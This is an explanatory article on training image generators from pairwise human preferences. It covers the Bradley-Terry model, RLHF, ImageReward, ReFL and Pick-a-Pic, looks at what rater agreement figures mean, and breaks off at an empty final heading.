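# Training image generators on human choices: how well pairwise preferences capture what users want

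## What a user wants, what a prompt says and what a comparison records

A text-to-image generator is a program that makes a picture from a typed request, called a prompt. Developers train it on captioned images, and since about 2023 many have added a stage that uses human choices. A person looks at two pictures made for the same prompt and marks the better one. Researchers fit a score to many thousands of these choices, then adjust the generator until its pictures score higher. They also use the score to measure success, assuming that a high-scoring picture is one users want.

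That assumption is weaker for short prompts. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), by Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, quotes a 1995 dialogue in which the computer scientist Rosalind Picard used the example "city scene". Arthur wants skyscrapers, a skyline, cars and smog, while Beth thinks of landscaped greenery around each building and colourful people milling about. A smoggy skyline would please Arthur but disappoint Beth, and because both would type the same prompt, nobody could tell from it which of them had asked.

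### Intent, prompt, choice and score

The user's intent is the image, or range of images, that the person writing the prompt wanted, including whatever they left unsaid. The prompt is only the text. A pairwise label records which of two images for the same prompt some person preferred, or that they called a tie. A preference score is the number a model gives to an image and its prompt after learning from many pairwise labels. Arthur and Beth, who have different intents behind the same prompt, would give opposite labels to the same pair of images, but each image would have a single score for both of them.

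Prompts leave out much of what users want. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) treats an intent as a set of visual features, each with a desired value. An underspecified prompt fixes only a few of those values, so many complete intents fit it. Pranav M R and colleagues measured how many missing details a language model can guess. They split detailed written descriptions of photographs into separate details, hid between one and fifteen of them, and had a language model write a natural-sounding request from the rest. Another language model then tried to write out the full description. It recovered 14.8% of the hidden details from the request alone, and 78.2% after it was trained to ask questions and could ask a simulated user one question per hidden detail. Human participants also left details out, even though they could look at the target photograph the whole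 time and their first prompts had a median length of 74 words.

The 14.8% probably overstates the loss for an ordinary user, who may not care what wood the breakfast table is made of. The wood would matter if the picture were for a furniture catalogue, an example from the same paper. A user's intent can also be less definite than a photograph. Pranav M R and colleagues concede that people often delegate with uncertain or changing preferences, and sometimes want the machine to decide. Those users find out what they like by looking, so a choice between two pictures may be better evidence of what they want than any prompt.

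A choice covers only the images on offer, so if both are skylines, Beth will pick the one she minds less. The choice also depends on what the person takes "better" to mean. In *Draw and Tell* (2026), a judge compared images for the one-word request "water", with instructions to favour a clear depiction that makes "sensible and rich choices" about everything the request left open. The judge gave 8 out of 10 to a close-up of a splashing droplet and 6 to a plain rippled surface, calling the latter "correct but generic". Someone who needed a background for a slide would have wanted the rippled surface.

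Many datasets rely on raters who judge images for prompts that other people wrote, so they may misread what the user wanted. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) warned of the same problem with text in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their raters had only the prompt to go on and could misinterpret the user's request.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, give a rough idea of the size of this gap for images. They collected 25,205 choices from a chat channel where users typed a prompt, received a few images (usually four) from a bot, and sent one back for refinement. Other people who tried to predict the users' picks were right 42.0% of the time, compared with 26.1% for random guessing. Some of the misses were probably near-ties, in which the user's own pick was close to arbitrary, so a miss doesn't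 always mean that the guesser misread what the user wanted. The picks did carry information that older measures lacked. The Inception Score, a standard automatic measure of image quality, was almost the same for the chosen images (16.27) as for the rejected ones (16.23), while a model the team trained on the picks predicted new ones 43.5% of the time, slightly better than the human guessers.

### Which kind of wanting a label can measure

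"What the user wants" can mean several things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel separated goals that people conflate when they ask for AI that does what humans want. A system can follow instructions, doing literally what it is told, or expressed intentions, doing what the speaker meant. It can follow revealed preferences, which an observer infers from a person's behaviour, or informed preferences, which the person would have if rational and well informed. It can serve the person's interests, meaning what is objectively good for them. Or it can act on values, doing what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines that.

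In these terms, a prompt is an instruction, Arthur's skyline is an intention, and a pairwise label is closest to a revealed preference. That term fits the chat users' labels well, because they acted on their picks, but it fits a paid rater's answer about a stranger's request less well. Ouyang and colleagues describe their data as the "stated preferences" of a specific group. A label can measure intention only indirectly, when the prompt's author makes the choice and at least one of the images is close to what they had in mind. It does not measure interests or values. A person may prefer the slimmer of two generated portraits of themselves and be no better off for having it, and the label would be the same if the picture demeaned somebody else.

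Behaviour is ambiguous evidence even of people's preferences. Gabriel points out that many different goals can explain the same choice. Arthur may have voted for a skyline because he likes tall buildings, likes grey, or preferred the sharper picture. Gabriel also notes that people adapt their preferences to what they have come to expect, and that an observer can learn from choices only about situations people actually meet.

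Preference labels are still useful. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are informative about those things and can serve as a proxy for them, though they are not the target. It also distinguishes judging something good of its kind from preferring it all things considered. This distinction matters a good deal for images, because a rater can tell which of two images is the better skyline even if the user has no use for it.

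### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most of the generators that developers tune on human choices are diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many small steps. In training, a program takes a real captioned image and mixes in a known amount of random noise. A neural network receives the noisy image, the noise level and the caption, and predicts the noise. Training reduces the average squared error of that prediction:

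loss = average of ‖noise added − noise predicted‖²

The program makes a picture by starting from pure noise. The network predicts the noise in it, the program removes a portion, and the process repeats until an image remains. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) describes the usual refinements. A text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers that steer every step. The steps run on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands at the end. The program can also make each prediction twice, with and without the text, and exaggerate the difference to strengthen the prompt's influence.

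This procedure uses no information about what people want. The network reaches a low loss by learning what captioned images on the web tend to look like, including dull and badly framed ones, and *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that image quality depends heavily on that collection. Captions also differ from prompts, because people write captions for pictures that already exist and seldom mention what makes them good, while users write prompts to ask for pictures that do not exist yet. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) give the example of file size in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. People rarely mention it in captions, so a user cannot get a small file by asking for one in the prompt.

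Imitating the data more exactly does not solve the problem. Black and colleagues cite earlier attempts to make diffusion training follow the statistical likelihood of the data more strictly, which often made the pictures worse. Developers have therefore added a separate stage for preferences. *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a 2024 survey by Liu, Shao and colleagues, reports that the makers of Stable Diffusion 3, for example, tuned its large base models on human choices after the ordinary training.

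### From choices to a score

To turn choices into numbers, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams from match results. It gives each image a score s, and the difference between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers one to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If image A scores 1.0 and image B scores 0.2, the difference is 0.8 and the formula predicts that people choose A 69% of the time. Equal scores give 50%. Conversely, the difference in scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people choose A. Odds of 69 to 31 are about 2.2 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.2 is about 0.8.

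Nobody observes the scores directly, so a neural network learns to produce them from the image and the prompt. For each labelled pair, training lowers

loss = −log sigmoid(s(chosen) − s(rejected))

With the scores above, a rater who picks A adds a loss of 0.37 and a rater who picks B adds 1.17. If 100 people judge this pair and 69 choose A, the total loss is smallest when the gap between the scores is 0.8, so the fitted scores reproduce the split. If all 100 choose A, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the labels alone don't limit the gap.

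In practice, 100 people almost never judge the same pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts two uses of the formula. A public contest between 130 chatbots had more than 1.7 million comparisons, which is plenty for estimating one score per chatbot. In a typical training set, each output appears in only one comparison, so a picture's score depends on what people chose among other pictures that the network represents as similar.

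The model also assumes that people judge all the images for a prompt on one shared scale. According to Sun and colleagues, this means that each output has a single true value, which each rater perceives with some personal bias, and the formula treats differences in bias as random noise. Arthur's and Beth's choices are then treated as two noisy readings of one quantity, and an even split between people like them yields the same zero gap as an even split among people who have no preference. A single scale also rules out cycles. If people prefer A to B for its colour, B to C for its composition and C to A for its subject, no three scores can reproduce the pattern. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report that human preferences do contain such cycles, which arise when different attributes decide different comparisons.

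Another assumption is that the prompt supplies all the context. The score depends only on the image and the prompt, not on who asked or what the picture was for, so the same image and prompt get the same score for the furniture catalogue and the family blog.

Comparisons also rank images without measuring how good each one is. Adding 10 to both scores in the example leaves the prediction at 69%. If both images in every pair share a prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt wouldn't change the fit, so the labels give no basis for comparing the score of a city with the score of a bowl of fruit. A rater who thinks both images are dreadful can give the same labels as one who would happily use either. A pointwise rating, which scores one image on an absolute scale such as 1 to 5, would distinguish the two raters.

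How much harm these assumptions do depends on how the scores are used. Sun and colleagues argue that a score used to pick good outputs only has to rank them correctly, so the exact shape of the curve matters little. Some evidence also supports a shared scale, at least among people doing the same job. When Ouyang and colleagues trained scoring models on some of their raters and tested them on others, the models predicted 69.6% of the new raters' choices, against 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. But those raters judged text under the same instructions, and taste in pictures may well vary more.

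### Training against the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that score well under a model of human preferences. Ouyang and colleagues used the standard three-step version to build InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model that follows instructions. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, which the language model learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and a second model, called the reward model, learned to score answers with the loss above. In the last step, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. Raters preferred the result to the original GPT-3 85% of the time, which largely explains why people working on images copied the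 method.

Fine-tuning an image generator usually starts from a trained diffusion model. Black and colleagues treat each denoising step as a decision and give the reward once, for the finished picture. Reward models built from human choices are still in regular use. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) trains against three of them, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the generator directly on the preference labels.

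The last step normally includes a restraint. The quantity to maximise is

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is a statistical measure, the KL divergence, of how far the model's outputs have shifted, and β sets the price of shifting. Raheja and Pochhi give the formula for the best solution, in which each output's original probability is multiplied by e^(score/β). Apply it to the images that scored 1.0 and 0.2, and suppose that the generator made them equally often at the start. With β at 1, it ends up making A about 2.2 times as often as B, the same 69 to 31 split as the human choices. With β at 0.1, the ratio is nearly 3,000 to 1. The labels are the same in both cases, and the 31% who preferred B have all but vanished from the second.

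Developers therefore have to choose not only a formula but also who judges the images, what the judges are asked, whose choices are pooled, and how hard to push the generator towards the resulting score in training. The choice of judge matters because the prompt's author knows what the picture was for, while another rater has to guess. The wording of the question matters because the prettier picture may not be the one that matches the request.

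## ImageReward: trained raters judge other people's prompts

In 2023 a team from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI hired raters to judge images made from other people's prompts. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset and the reward model the team trained on it, also called ImageReward. The team presented it as the first general-purpose reward model for text-to-image generation. The model is old for the field, but researchers still use it to evaluate new generators. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026) calls it "widely adopted for automatic evaluation".

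### From a chat server to 136,892 pairs

The prompts came from a public chat server where people typed requests to a bot running the generator Stable Diffusion. For *DiffusionDB*, Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) had downloaded 1.8 million of these prompts and 14 million of the resulting images. For each image they kept the prompt, the generator's settings, the time and a scrambled username. They had no record of what the picture was for or whether the person who asked for it liked it.

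To cover many topics, Xu and colleagues linked each prompt to the 150 most similar ones and repeatedly picked prompts that had many neighbours still unchosen. They selected 10,000 prompts, each with four to nine of its original images. A professional annotation company supplied the raters, nearly all college-educated. Candidates studied a written guide and took a test, and the team rejected those whose answers differed too much from those of the researchers and the other raters. Inspectors checked every annotation and reassigned invalid ones to someone else.

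A rater first chose a category for the prompt, such as "people" or "outdoor scenes", and ticked a box if the user's intent was unclear. Next the rater scored each image from 1 to 7 on its match with the text, its fidelity and its overall quality, and ticked boxes for defects such as malformed bodies. The rater then ranked the images by dragging them into five slots, with at most two images in each. The rater could not submit a ranking that contradicted the earlier scores.

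After two months the team had valid rankings for 8,878 prompts. Splitting these into pairs and leaving out ties gave 136,892 comparisons, or about 15 per prompt. A single rater ranked all the images for a prompt, so its pairs all reflect one person's opinion.

### How the guide settles conflicts

The guide, which the paper prints in full, has three criteria. Alignment means the image shows the objects, properties and relationships in the prompt. Fidelity means things have the right shape (Spider-Man should have two legs). Harmlessness means the image would not hurt or distress anyone. When the criteria conflict, the guide says that for most tasks "fidelity and harmlessness are more important than image-text alignment". It makes an exception if one image clearly matches the text better, falls only slightly short on the other two criteria and avoids sensitive areas, which seem to include errors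 in people's bodies.

One of the guide's prompts is "a little girl sitting in front of a sewing machine". Suppose one image shows the girl at the machine with a malformed hand, and a second shows a flawless girl and no machine. On the most natural reading of the rule, raters should prefer the second image. Someone making a poster for a sewing class would have chosen the first and cropped out the hand. Cases like this were probably common, because raters found body defects in about 21% of the images.

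The fidelity scores also reflected both correctness and beauty. The guide reserves a 7 for pictures that have no errors and are "beautiful and coordinated", so a plain but accurate image loses marks, although "fidelity" suggests a measure of accuracy.

Much of the image guide's wording follows the instructions that Ouyang and colleagues wrote for judging text, which put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases, with a very similar exception. The image guide replaces truthfulness with fidelity and helpfulness, which Ouyang and colleagues had defined as following the user's intention, with alignment. But Ouyang and colleagues used that order only for their final evaluations, and told raters to put helpfulness first when labeling training data. Xu and colleagues used the evaluation order for training labels, so their reward model was trained on rankings that usually put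 fidelity and harmlessness above alignment with the prompt.

*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes ImageReward as putting more weight on the match with the text than PickScore does, a score trained on users' own choices. A rater who has to mark alignment for every image will at least check it, but a user picking a favourite may not.

### Whose judgement the label records

The prompt's author took no part in the labelling. Under the guide, raters should imagine themselves as the author and consider questions such as how happy they would be to receive this image for this text. If a request is confusing or has two plausible meanings, they should use their best judgement to infer the intent. Many raters were further removed from the author because they worked with machine translations of the prompts into Chinese. The guide suggests an image search for unfamiliar artists and cultural references, and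 raters may ignore a word they don't understand if it seems not to affect the scoring.

Such words were frequent in DiffusionDB prompts. About 15% name the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% mention the portfolio site ArtStation, according to *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023). Some prompts ask for incompatible styles, such as a Renaissance oil painting that is also hyperrealist. Wu, Hao and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts for their own dataset, and that example became a plain sentence about a regal depiction of the goddess Isis. The new version is easier to judge, but it omits the oil painting, which the prompt's author may have cared about.

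Each label is therefore a rater's guess at what a stranger wanted. The rater followed the researchers' rules and had passed a test of how well they agreed with the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were aligning their model to their own preferences as well as their raters', because they wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases.

Xu and colleagues objected that datasets of users' clicks are noisy and follow no consistent standard. Trained raters check for problems such as a third leg or a demeaning caricature, and apply roughly the same test from day to day. The team granted that "a thousand readers have a thousand Hamlets", but held that people can reach a consensus on generated images if they have objective criteria.

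### What 65% agreement means

To test that consensus, Xu and colleagues had several people judge the same 778 pairs, from 40 other prompts. Two raters chose the same image 65.3% of the time and two researchers did so 71.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The reward model picked the rater's preferred image in 65.1% of 6,399 test comparisons.

It is tempting to conclude that the model judges as well as a person and can't do better, but the numbers don't settle either point. Suppose that all pairs are equally hard and that each rater picks the more popular image with probability p. Two raters agree when both pick it or both miss it:

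p² + (1 − p)² = 0.653, so p ≈ 0.78

A model that always picked the more popular image would then match a single rater 78% of the time, well above the raters' agreement with each other. Suppose instead that 30.6% of the pairs are obvious to everyone and the rest are toss-ups. Agreement is again 0.306 + 0.694/2 = 0.653, but now no model could match a single rater more than 65.3% of the time. ImageReward's 65.1% could therefore be close to the best possible result or about 13 points short of it. *NegT2IBench* (2026) similarly warns that its own raters' agreement is a reference point, not an upper bound, and that exceeding it does not make a model more reliable than a human.

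Later results suggest there isn't much room left for improvement. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, compared eight scoring models on ImageReward's test pairs, and the best reached 67.5%. Their own model, trained on 1.5 million pairs, got 66.8%. But the newer models learned from different raters under different instructions, which would also lower their accuracy. Within ImageReward's own data, increasing the number of training prompts from 1,000 to 8,000 raised accuracy only from 63.1% to 65.1%.

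Agreement between raters depends heavily on how different the images are, so the 65% figure doesn't show that people's tastes in pictures hardly overlap. Wu, Hao and colleagues found 65.2% agreement when raters compared two versions of Stable Diffusion, but 93.1% when one of the images came from GLIDE, a much weaker generator. All of ImageReward's images came from Stable Diffusion, so many of its pairs must have been similar. Agreement also depends on how ties are counted. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), pairs of raters agreed 83.8% of the time when both chose an image rather than a tie. With ties counted as a third answer, agreement was 0.49 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

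The test set was also favourable. Xu and colleagues took its 466 prompts from raters who agreed more with the researchers. That probably removed careless labels, but it means the 65.1% measures agreement with people who already tended to see images as the researchers did. None of these percentages reflects the judgement of the person who wrote the prompt. Two raters who apply the guide's rule to the girl and the sewing machine will agree with each other, and both will reject the picture that person needed. Ma and colleagues measured ImageReward's accuracy at 61.1% on pairs from Pick-a-Pic, where users judged images for their own prompts.

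### Against CLIP score and FID

The evidence for ImageReward looks better when the comparison is with what researchers used before. One older measure, CLIP score, uses a pair of neural networks trained on captioned images. One network turns the picture into a list of numbers, the other does the same for the text, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

CLIP score ∝ (image · text) / (‖image‖ ‖text‖)

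*CLIPScore* (2021) introduced a metric for judging captions. It measures whether a picture and a text match. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that it can miss failures in realism, visual quality or fine composition.

The other measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), dates from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). A program runs a set of generated images and a set of real ones through Inception, an image-classifying network, and works out the mean m and covariance C of the network's internal features for each set. The distance between the two sets is

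FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

FID measures how closely a collection of generated images statistically resembles real photographs, and a lower score is better. It doesn't take the prompt into account and can't score a single image. *Human Preference Score* (2023) reports that FID, like the Inception Score, was much the same for the pictures that chat users picked and the ones they rejected.

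Xu and colleagues themselves ranked six generators on 100 user prompts, following their guide, and then ranked the same generators by each automatic measure. For FID they used the customary captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and they ran ImageReward on those captions as well.

| Generator | Wins in human ranking | Rank by ImageReward, user prompts | Rank by CLIP score, user prompts | Rank by ImageReward, COCO | Rank by FID, COCO |
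|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openjourney | 507 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1-base | 463 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| DALL-E 2 | 390 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 362 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Versatile Diffusion | 340 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| CogView 2 | 74 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Rank correlation with humans | | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.09 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a generator's two ranks and n is the number of generators. With only six generators, moving one by a few places changes the correlation a lot. CLIP score's correlation is only 0.60, mainly because it ranks Stable Diffusion 1.4 first instead of fourth, and the generators in third, fourth and fifth place had similar numbers of wins. FID's 0.09 was measured on different prompts, a set of captions, so it is fairer to compare it with ImageReward's 0.77 on the same captions. The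 gap is still wide, but the people who wrote the guide also supplied the human ranking.

Ma and colleagues later repeated the exercise with 11 mostly newer generators and their own human rankings. ImageReward's correlation with those rankings was 0.77 and CLIP score's was 0.30. An aesthetic predictor that uses only the image reached 0.76. So a score can rank generators about as well as ImageReward without using the prompt, presumably because the better generators also make better-looking pictures.

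ImageReward did well on a harder test, choosing among eight images for one prompt. Raters picked the best and worst images for each of 371 prompts. ImageReward ranked the raters' favourite first 39.6% of the time, against 27.2% for CLIP score and 12.5% for chance. It ranked their least favourite last 49.1% of the time, against 29.7% for CLIP score.

### ReFL: sending the score back into the generator

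A user could use such a score to pick the best of 64 generated images, but that is slow. Xu and colleagues wanted a generator that did better on the first attempt. The reinforcement learning used for language models needs the probability of a whole output, and they said diffusion models could not supply it. (Black and colleagues avoided this problem in the same year by treating each denoising step as a decision.) Xu and colleagues instead proposed reward feedback learning, or ReFL, which relies on the reward model being a neural network itself. A program can calculate how a small change in each part of the image would raise or lower the score, which is called the gradient, and carry that calculation back through the generator to adjust its weights.

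The difficulty is choosing the denoising step at which to do this. At any step, the generator can skip the remaining ones and predict the finished image directly. Early on, many pictures are still compatible with the noise, so the prediction is a blurry mix of them, whereas ImageReward learned only from finished images. In a 40-step run, ImageReward's scores were uniformly low up to about step 15. Good images began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and after step 30 the scores generally separated the good from the bad. In one example from Xu and colleagues, two versions of a mountain landscape scored 0.35 and −2.15 at step 30, and 0.59 and −1.62 at the end.

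Each round of ReFL works as follows:

1. The program makes an ordinary training update on a captioned image, which keeps the generator close to its original skill.
2. It takes a user prompt, starts from random noise and picks a random stopping point between steps 30 and 40.
3. It denoises up to that point without tracking gradients.
4. It runs one more step with tracking switched on, predicts the finished image from the result and decodes it.
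5. ImageReward scores the image, and the program converts the score into a loss that falls as the score rises.
6. The program passes the gradient of that loss back through the decoder and the one tracked step, and adjusts the generator's weights.

The model uses the same weights at every step, so a correction learned at step 34 also affects the other steps. Choosing the step at random turned out to be necessary, because training was very unstable and the results were bad when the team always used the final step.

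The restriction to late steps seems to come more from the scorer than from the images. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) describes scoring models that predict preferences from heavily noised images. One correctly predicted 63.1% of the choices in ImageReward's data, not far below the original model's accuracy on clean images.

Xu and colleagues applied ReFL to Stable Diffusion 1.4. People ranked the images in the same way as for the dataset, and preferred the trained model's images to the original's in 58.8% of comparisons on user prompts and 58.5% on a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Picking the best of 64 images by ImageReward score had a larger effect, winning 73.3% of comparisons with the original, so the training achieved only part of the improvement possible with the score. A rival method, which repeatedly retrained the generator on its own highest-scoring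 images, won 49.9% of comparisons after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. Xu and colleagues attributed this decline to overfitting.

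## Pick-a-Pic: users judge images made from their own prompts

ImageReward's raters had to guess what a stranger wanted. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) instead used a public web app to ask people which images they preferred for their own prompts. They released these choices as an open dataset, along with PickScore, a preference score trained on them. They argued that paid raters also lack the motivation to write creative prompts.

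### Two images at a time

A user of the app types a prompt, such as "a panda bear as a mad scientist", and gets two images. The user picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and this continues until the user edits or clears the prompt. In a pilot, the team also tried showing two or four images without a tie option. Showing two images with a tie option kept users most interested and produced the most agreement between raters.

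The team advertised the app on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Users had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account. Each could make at most 1,000 choices at first, and the team raised this limit from time to time. The team banned people who generated sexual or otherwise unsafe content, ran several copies of the app at once or clicked implausibly fast. It also removed prompts that contained phrases from a blocklist.

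The version used in the published experiments has 583,747 training examples from 37,523 prompts by 4,375 users. That is about 16 comparisons per prompt and 133 per user. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, variants of the larger Stable Diffusion XL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion. *FestDPO* (2026), a method for tuning fast generators, uses a later version with 851,293 pairs.

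The comparisons for a prompt aren't independent, because the favourite stays on screen. An image that wins early can appear in a dozen pairs, while most of its rivals appear in one. The users were also people who had seen a post about an image generator and wanted to try it. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* describes these real users as both the main strength of the data and its main caveat, since a self-selected community of online creators may have unusual prompts and tastes.

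### Choices taken from a Discord server

The first Human Preference Score dataset, built by Wu and colleagues, also records the choices of people who wrote the prompts. The team searched the history of a public channel on Discord, a chat platform, for messages in which a user sent back an image that a bot had generated. They found choices by 2,659 users, none of whom contributed more than 267.

Because these users wanted the bot to refine the image they picked, some probably chose the most promising draft over the best finished picture. Users couldn't record a tie. If they disliked all four images and typed a new prompt, the search found no choice to record, so the data leave out many of the bot's failures. Wu and colleagues also warn that the choices represent the taste of a small part of the world's population, and that experienced users had tweaked many of the prompts to get the best results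 from Stable Diffusion.

The choices were still good enough to improve a generator. Wu and colleagues used their score to sort generated images into good and bad, added "Weird image." to the start of the bad images' captions, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on both groups. They then steered the model away from that phrase when generating new images. Five people compared images from the old and new models on 100 prompts, judging which better matched what the prompt writer intended. The new model won the majority vote on 72 prompts, though the prompt writers themselves might have judged differently.

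### How PickScore handles a tie

PickScore starts from CLIP-H, a large version of the paired networks behind CLIP score. It combines their outputs for the prompt and the image into the score

s(prompt, image) = T × (text · image)

where T is a scaling factor that the model learns. For two images, the Bradley-Terry model again gives the probability that the user prefers the first, q₁ = sigmoid(s₁ − s₂), and q₂ = 1 − q₁. The label supplies the target probabilities p₁ and p₂, which are 1 and 0 if the user chose the first image, 0 and 1 if the user chose the second, and 0.5 each for a tie. Training lowers

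loss = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂)

where a term with p = 0 counts as zero. For a clear choice, this reduces to the usual Bradley-Terry loss. If the two images score 1.0 and 0.2, a tie adds a loss of 0.08, which falls to zero only when the two scores are equal. Ties therefore pull scores together. Xu and colleagues had dropped ties from ImageReward's training pairs and lost that information.

Kirstain and colleagues gave each example less weight the more examples its prompt had, so that one user's long session on a single idea wouldn't dominate. They also tried a loss closer to CLIP's original one, in which the chosen image had to outscore images made for other prompts too. With this loss, accuracy on the test described below fell from 70.5% to 65.2%. Learning to distinguish images made for different prompts apparently interferes with learning which of two images for the same prompt a user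 prefers.

### Can an outsider predict the author's choice?

For the main test, the team drew one comparison from each of 500 prompts, all by different users. Human judges who had not written the prompts tried to predict each user's answer. The team ran the same test on several automatic scores.

| Predictor | Score on 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Random baseline | 56.8% |
| Aesthetic predictor (ignores the prompt) | 56.8% |
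| CLIP-H, without tuning | 60.8% |
| ImageReward | 61.1% |
| Human Preference Score | 66.7% |
| Human judges | 68.0% |
| PickScore | 70.5% |

A prediction earned one point if it matched the user's answer, half a point if either the user or the predictor (but not both) called a tie, and nothing otherwise. Suppose that a share t of the users' answers are ties, and that a guesser says "tie" with probability g and otherwise flips a coin. On a pair where the user had a favourite, the guesser expects half a point either way. On a tied pair, the guesser expects g + (1 − g)/2. Overall,

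expected score = ½ + tg/2

Guessing at random between the two images gets 50% on average, while always answering "tie" gets 50% plus half the share of ties. That comes to 56.8% if 68 of the 500 answers were ties, which is probably where the baseline comes from. For each automatic score, the team counted a tie when the two probabilities were closer than a threshold, which they set to give the best result on separate validation data. If a score carried no useful information, the best threshold would make every result a tie. The aesthetic predictor also got 56.8%, which suggests that roughly this happened.

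The judges therefore earned 340 of a possible 500 points, compared with 284 for guessing. Their score was about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. If they never called a tie, they picked the user's favourite in about 71% of the pairs where the user had one.

### Missing intent, taste and noise

The users had an idea for an image, perhaps an incomplete one, and wrote a prompt that may have lacked details. Kirstain and colleagues explain the judges' modest result by noting that the judges were "oblivious to the original user's context, idea, and motivation". This must be part of the explanation, as it would be with Arthur's and Beth's city scenes.

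But PickScore did slightly better than the judges, also without access to the users' ideas. Its only inputs were the prompt and the two images, and it was trained on half a million examples of what the app's users tend to like. Ma and colleagues later reached 72.8% with a larger network whose training data included 350,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs. So around five points of the judges' shortfall came from something other than not knowing the users' intent. The judges were friends and colleagues of the research team, and their taste may have differed from that of people who answer a post on Reddit.

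Individual taste explains more of the choices. In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 631 frequent Pick-a-Pic users and scored images on 50 visual dimensions. Their model predicted about 69.5% of held-out choices with one set of weights for everybody and about 77% with separate weights for each user. A fondness for saturated colours carries over from one prompt to the next, so it differs from what a user intends for a particular picture. The 77% may be slightly too high, because Bai and colleagues describe holding out pairs, not whole prompts. Since the app keeps the favourite on screen, the same image could occur in both the training and the test pairs.

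Users are also inconsistent. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that some may have judged carelessly, and the published test has no repeated comparisons that would show how often a user gives a different answer the second time. Research on other pictures offers a rough idea. *Beautiful secrets* (2022), a study of using taste in images as a kind of password, reviews experiments in which people rated the same pictures twice. The correlation between the two rounds was typically 0.6 to 0.7, although in one experiment it ranged from −0.09 to 0.90 across individuals. If ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation r means that a person would prefer the same image of a random pair both times with probability

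½ + arcsin(r)/π

which is about 75% for r = 0.7. Someone who knew that person's underlying taste perfectly would do better, because only one of the two judgements would then contain noise. Putting √0.7 into the formula gives 82%. On that reckoning, noise alone would explain more than half of the judges' errors on the pairs where the user had a favourite. The estimate is crude. The experiments often limited viewing time, which adds noise, and Pick-a-Pic users could call a tie when they had no clear favourite, which removes some. On the other hand, two images for one prompt are usually more alike than two random pictures. Longer gaps don't seem to help, either. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), an annotator who rated some images again after six months reached a weighted kappa of only 0.54 with their earlier self, mostly through shifts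 of a single level on the scale.

If outsiders struggled mainly because prompts leave out some of what their authors want, they should find it harder to predict an author's choices than one another's. The available figures don't show this. Two ImageReward raters agreed 65.3% of the time, and Wu and colleagues found 63.5% agreement among people comparing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E. The software page for *HPS v2*, a later preference score, gives a single person's accuracy as 65.4% on a test set made with newer generators, including two families that Pick-a-Pic used. The Pick-a-Pic judges' accuracy of 68.0%, or roughly 71% without ties, is no worse than any of these figures. The images and instructions differed, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little reason to attribute the missing 32 points to what the prompts left out.

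With 500 pairs, each percentage also has a standard error of about two points. The judges clearly did better than chance. PickScore's 2.5-point lead over them could be due to luck, and the small margin of error the paper reports for PickScore covers only differences between training runs. Kirstain and colleagues call the performance "superhuman" and explain that they mean better than a human who doesn't know the user's context.

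A direct measurement would require some judges to read the author's own account of what the picture was for, and authors to answer some comparisons twice. How much better the informed judges predicted the author's choices than uninformed judges did would show how much the prompt left out. The repeated comparisons would show how much of the remaining disagreement was noise.

### Training on one group and testing on another

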